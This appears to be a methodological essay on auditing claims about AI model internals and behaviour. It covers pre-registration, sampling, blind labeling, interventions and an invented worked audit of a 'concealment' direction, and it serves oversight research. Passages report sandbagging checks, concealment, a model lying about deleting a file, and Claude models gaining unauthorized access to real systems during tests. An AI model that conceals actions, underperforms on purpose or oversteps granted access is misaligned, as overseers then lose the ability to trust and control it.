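A provenance record shows when data with different names come from the same source. Two corpora may both contain Wikipedia, and a label that a person approved may have started as a model's suggestion. For each item, the record should give the source and date, the query or prompt, the version of every model involved, the item's probability of selection and any random seed. These details are hard to recover later. Chen, for example, had to reconstruct the marks for Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests.

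Fixing the predictions in advance prevents auditors from adjusting the explanation until it passes. Suppose an auditor tries ten false explanations on the same transcripts, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Before gathering test data, the auditor should write down the explanation, the activation threshold, the pass mark and the rules for excluding items. In at least one test case, the explanation and its most plausible rival should predict opposite results. Otherwise both could pass. Chen set a good example by registering decision rules before the main analyses and labeling later analyses as post hoc.

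Each kind of separation in the third criterion guards against a different mistake. New documents reduce the risk of coincidental matches, and a new corpus helps expose gaps in the old one. A different model family guards against private codes and favoritism but does little to prevent errors that leading models share. For search evaluation, Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for testing, though they consider a majority vote among several models more robust if it excludes any judge related to the system under test.

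Anthropic's audits don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs from the audited model's training, except where it notes otherwise. This makes it less likely that the model has simply learned to pass the test, but it doesn't separate the investigator from the judge.

### Choosing the examples

A search for concealment will tend to return obvious cases, and the result may say little about the rest of the log. To correct for this, the auditor can give every transcript i a known, nonzero chance πᵢ of entering the sample. The estimated number of cases in the whole log is then

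Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sampled transcripts and yᵢ is 1 for a case and 0 otherwise. A transcript with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times.

Even a random sample with no cases of a behavior limits how common that behavior is likely to be. For n transcripts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Anthropic checked random samples of 500 and 300 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no signs of it that would have affected the results. The limits are therefore about 0.6% and 1%, provided that the grader model can recognize sandbagging.

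A second retriever gives a rough idea of what both searches missed. If one search finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 20 cases appear in both, they have found 50 different cases. If the searches were independent, the estimated total would be

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

so about ten cases would still be missing. Retrievers tend to favor the same documents, which makes the overlap larger and this estimate too low. With generated examples, the auditor should report the score for each generator instead of only the average, because a large difference suggests that one of the scores depends on a generator's habits.

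### Scoring

Chen proposes reporting every score beside the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanations, tested on the same items. That rule is chosen from a set fixed in advance. A score counts as evidence for the explanation only if it is higher than the rule's score and falls to that level or below when the explanations are shuffled.

For a tool such as an NLA, the equivalent baseline is an investigator who has only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that case studies separate what a reader could see in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. In the browser-game example, a reader could see from the transcript that the model hadn't run any tests, but only the tool revealed that the model was aware of this.

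The people who label the blind subsample shouldn't see the explanation, the activations or any model's labels. Auditors need to compare these people's labels with the model's item by item, because averages can match even when individual labels differ. Dietz and colleagues cite research on conversational systems in which two methods ranked the systems identically although their agreement on individual labels was only 0.12 to 0.61. A subsample of 100 transcripts is enough for a rough check. If people agree with the model on 90 of them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

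### Interventions and the final claim

An intervention tests whether a direction helps cause the behavior it tracks. The auditor removes the direction and compares the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size. If the direction has no special effect, there is a 1 in 20 chance that removing it has a larger effect than removing any of 19 random directions. Auditors without access to the weights can edit the prompt instead, and use irrelevant edits as the control.

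Finally, the auditor should state what the tests covered. Anthropic, for example, notes that most of its audit sessions were in English and that the activations in its NLA analysis came from an early version of the model. The auditor should also choose verbs that fit the evidence. Karvonen and colleagues point out that auditors often read activations after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception could be very different from an intention to deceive. "Intended to hide the error" is therefore a stronger claim than "represents that it hid the error", and it needs evidence from before the act.

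### A worked audit: does a direction represent concealment?

Claims about concealment appear in real audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools detected features related to concealment in an earlier Claude model. The audit below and all its numbers are invented.

An auditor asks a language model to write 200 dialogues in which an AI assistant conceals something it has done, and 200 ordinary ones. Using half of each set, the auditor computes a direction: the average activations on concealment dialogues minus the average on ordinary ones. In the other half, the direction fires on 94 of 100 concealment dialogues and 6 of 100 ordinary ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. The auditor reports that the direction represents concealment.

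The provenance record shows that one model wrote all the dialogues from a single prompt. The auditor rereads the test dialogues and finds that the assistant breaks a rule in 97 of the concealment dialogues and only 3 of the ordinary ones. The label "broken rules" would therefore fit these results about as well as "concealment".

The auditor writes down both labels and two cases for which they predict different results. If the direction represents concealment, it should fire when the model hides something without breaking a rule, but not when the model breaks a rule and admits it. The auditor sets a pass mark of 0.80. People then write new scenarios, the target model acts in them, and readers who can't see the activations sort the sessions until there are 100 of each type.

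| What the model does | Sessions in which the direction fires | Should fire if it represents concealment | Should fire if it represents broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks a rule and hides it | 88 of 100 | yes | yes |
| breaks a rule and admits it | 84 of 100 | no | yes |
| breaks no rule but hides something | 14 of 100 | yes | no |
| breaks no rule and hides nothing | 6 of 100 | no | no |

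The direction fires in 192 sessions, of which 102 involve concealment. It stays silent in 208, of which 110 involve none. The two labels score

concealment: ½ × (102/192 + 110/208) = 0.53

broken rules: ½ × (172/192 + 180/208) = 0.88

"Concealment" scores barely above the 0.50 expected from a shuffled label. "Broken rules" passes, and the test is fair to that label too because the auditor wrote it down before gathering the new sessions. The auditor then repeats the test with scenarios from two language models made by different companies, to check that the result doesn't depend on the human-written scenarios. "Concealment" scores 0.55 and 0.51.

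Next, the auditor examines the direction in a log of 200,000 sessions from real use. A search for concealment returns 2,000 of them. The auditor takes a random sample from these and another from the rest, and readers label both samples.

| | Found by the search | Not found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| sessions in the log | 2,000 | 198,000 |
| sessions sampled | 200 | 400 |
| weight of each sampled session | 10 | 495 |
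| direction fires | 120 | 20 |
| direction fires and the model conceals something | 36 | 0 |

In the sessions found by the search, 36 of the 120 firings, or 30%, involve concealment. For the whole log, the estimates are

firings: 120 × 10 + 20 × 495 = 11,100

firings with concealment: 36 × 10 + 0 × 495 = 360

so only about 3% of all firings involve concealment. This estimate is uncertain, because the second sample contains just 20 firings. Finding no concealment among them is compatible with a true share of up to about 14%, which would raise the overall figure to about 16%. Even then, a monitor that treated every firing as concealment would be wrong most of the time.

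For the intervention, the auditor uses 200 sessions in which the model breaks a rule. The model admits this in 31% of them normally and in 34% with the direction removed. Removing 19 random directions, one at a time, changes the rate by between −5 and +6 points, so the 3-point increase is unremarkable.

The revised claim is that, in English-language sessions with this version of the model, the direction is usually active when the model has broken a rule, whether or not the model hides this. The auditor found no clear evidence that the direction represents concealment or that removing it makes the model more open. The direction may still be useful for detecting rule violations.

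### What to do first

If two people each spent ten minutes reading each of the 400 new sessions and the 600 from the log, this audit would take 333 hours in total, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Auditors should save the full procedure for findings that affect an important decision.

If an auditor has only a day, the most useful step is to write down a prediction on which the explanation and its strongest rival differ, then test it on a few examples. In the worked audit, 20 sessions in which the model admitted breaking a rule would have been enough. The direction would have fired in about 17 of them, compared with the one or two expected if the concealment label were correct. After that, the auditor should run the baselines, check where the existing data came from, and narrow the claim to what the data cover. These later steps require no new examples, and removing documents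 that appear in both the explanation data and the test data takes only minutes.

With a week or two, the auditor can add a random sample and have people label it blind, which satisfies two criteria in one round of reading. An intervention comes next, or earlier if the claim is about what causes a behavior. A second corpus, a scorer from another model family, and a second retriever or generator come last because they take the most work, and switching to another company's model has brought little measured benefit. But if one model wrote all the examples, finding a second source should be one of the first steps.

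### Existing checklists and rules

The closest existing checklist is the Minimum Reporting Checklist that van der Ben and colleagues propose for automated interpretability scores. It has five fields: the corpus, how the examples were sampled, the number of independent draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They also propose a Stability Check, in which researchers repeat the evaluation while changing one factor, such as the draw. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation coefficient is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

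The checklist has no field for the scorer, the source of the labels or a baseline that doesn't use the explanation. It checks reliability, and van der Ben and colleagues state that passing doesn't guarantee validity. A circular test can be very reliable because it can miss the same error every time.

Other parts of the nine criteria already appear in separate sources. Chen's rule covers baselines, and Dietz and colleagues cover human labels and related judges. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations, though they note that it is often hard to design a change that isolates the suspected cause. These recommendations come from different kinds of research, so an auditor who follows only one will leave some problems unaddressed.

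Laws also influence what developers publish. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under this framework, outside evaluators test different versions of a model and their findings contribute to decisions about risk and release, though Anthropic runs most of the evaluations itself.

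Outsiders can't always check the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on internal test frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that aren't available through public interfaces. Simula adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and test data leaking into training. A provenance record would show outsiders which models had shaped the data, though they still couldn't rerun such tests.

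### Is full independence possible?

No audit can be fully independent, but the likelihood-ratio standard doesn't require it to be. A closely related reviewer can still find real problems. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the alignment assessment for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but that its list of blind spots left out some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. A related model's approval is weak evidence, but an omission it reports is a real finding if people can confirm it.

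### Human labels are biased too

People may accept a model's label too readily if they see it first, which blind labeling prevents. They may also mistake a polite omission for concealment or overlook a lie in a long technical transcript. Having two readers label each transcript shows how much these errors matter. If the readers often disagree, the definition of concealment is probably too vague to test, and the auditor should fix it before blaming the model's labels.

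Two readers can also agree and both be wrong, so the auditor can mix in some sessions where the system's records show what happened, such as one in which the model deleted a file and claimed to have kept it. The readers' accuracy on these sessions gives a rough idea of how far to trust them on the rest. An intervention provides a further check if software can measure the outcome, such as whether the model sent a required report.

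### Rare behaviors

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare behaviors. In response to Mythos 5's review, Anthropic wrote that some behaviors are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterize them, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, scanned about 141,000, and found three incidents. The agent had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set later, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation organization METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

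Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still do so about 5% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after learning about these four, so it may have been better at finding them than at finding unknown incidents.

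A random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage didn't flag would be a weak check for missed incidents. If a sample of 3,000 contained none, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate would be 0.1%, which still allows for 472,000 incidents. A better check is to hide 100 known or staged incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. This only measures the search's success on those kinds of incidents, but the result is much easier to interpret.

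Neither check would have found the transcripts that the first search left out, because a test within the searched set can't reveal what is missing from it. A complete record of which test runs had internet access might have revealed the missing transcripts. For rare behaviors, records of where transcripts came from may therefore be more useful than random sampling.

### Limited access

Outside auditors often can't see a model's activations. To evaluate Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API that showed the model's reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again used API access and information from Anthropic. Both evaluations assessed the models' ability to do AI research, not their alignment, but an alignment auditor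 with the same access couldn't test a claim about a direction in the activations.

METR disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit its summaries before METR approved the final text. Such disclosures help readers judge how independent the auditor is from the developer, but not whether the test itself is independent. An outside organization that uses the developer's transcripts, labels and models inherits their errors. It is also possible for a developer's own staff to run a test that meets all nine criteria.

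An auditor with only API access can still commit to predictions in advance, edit prompts and have people label the responses. If a test needs activations, the developer can run it for the auditor. The auditor would send the explanation, the threshold and the pass mark, then choose sessions at random from a numbered list of the whole log. The developer would return the activations for those sessions without learning how people had labeled them. The auditor could also add its own sessions with known outcomes to check that the developer had run the test correctly.

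This arrangement lets the developer keep its weights private, but the auditor has to trust that the list is complete. Confidentiality can also limit what the developer discloses. Anthropic mentions two further observations by outside partners that it couldn't describe in detail without a third party's approval. If an auditor can't verify that the list covers the whole log, the claim should cover only the sessions on the list.
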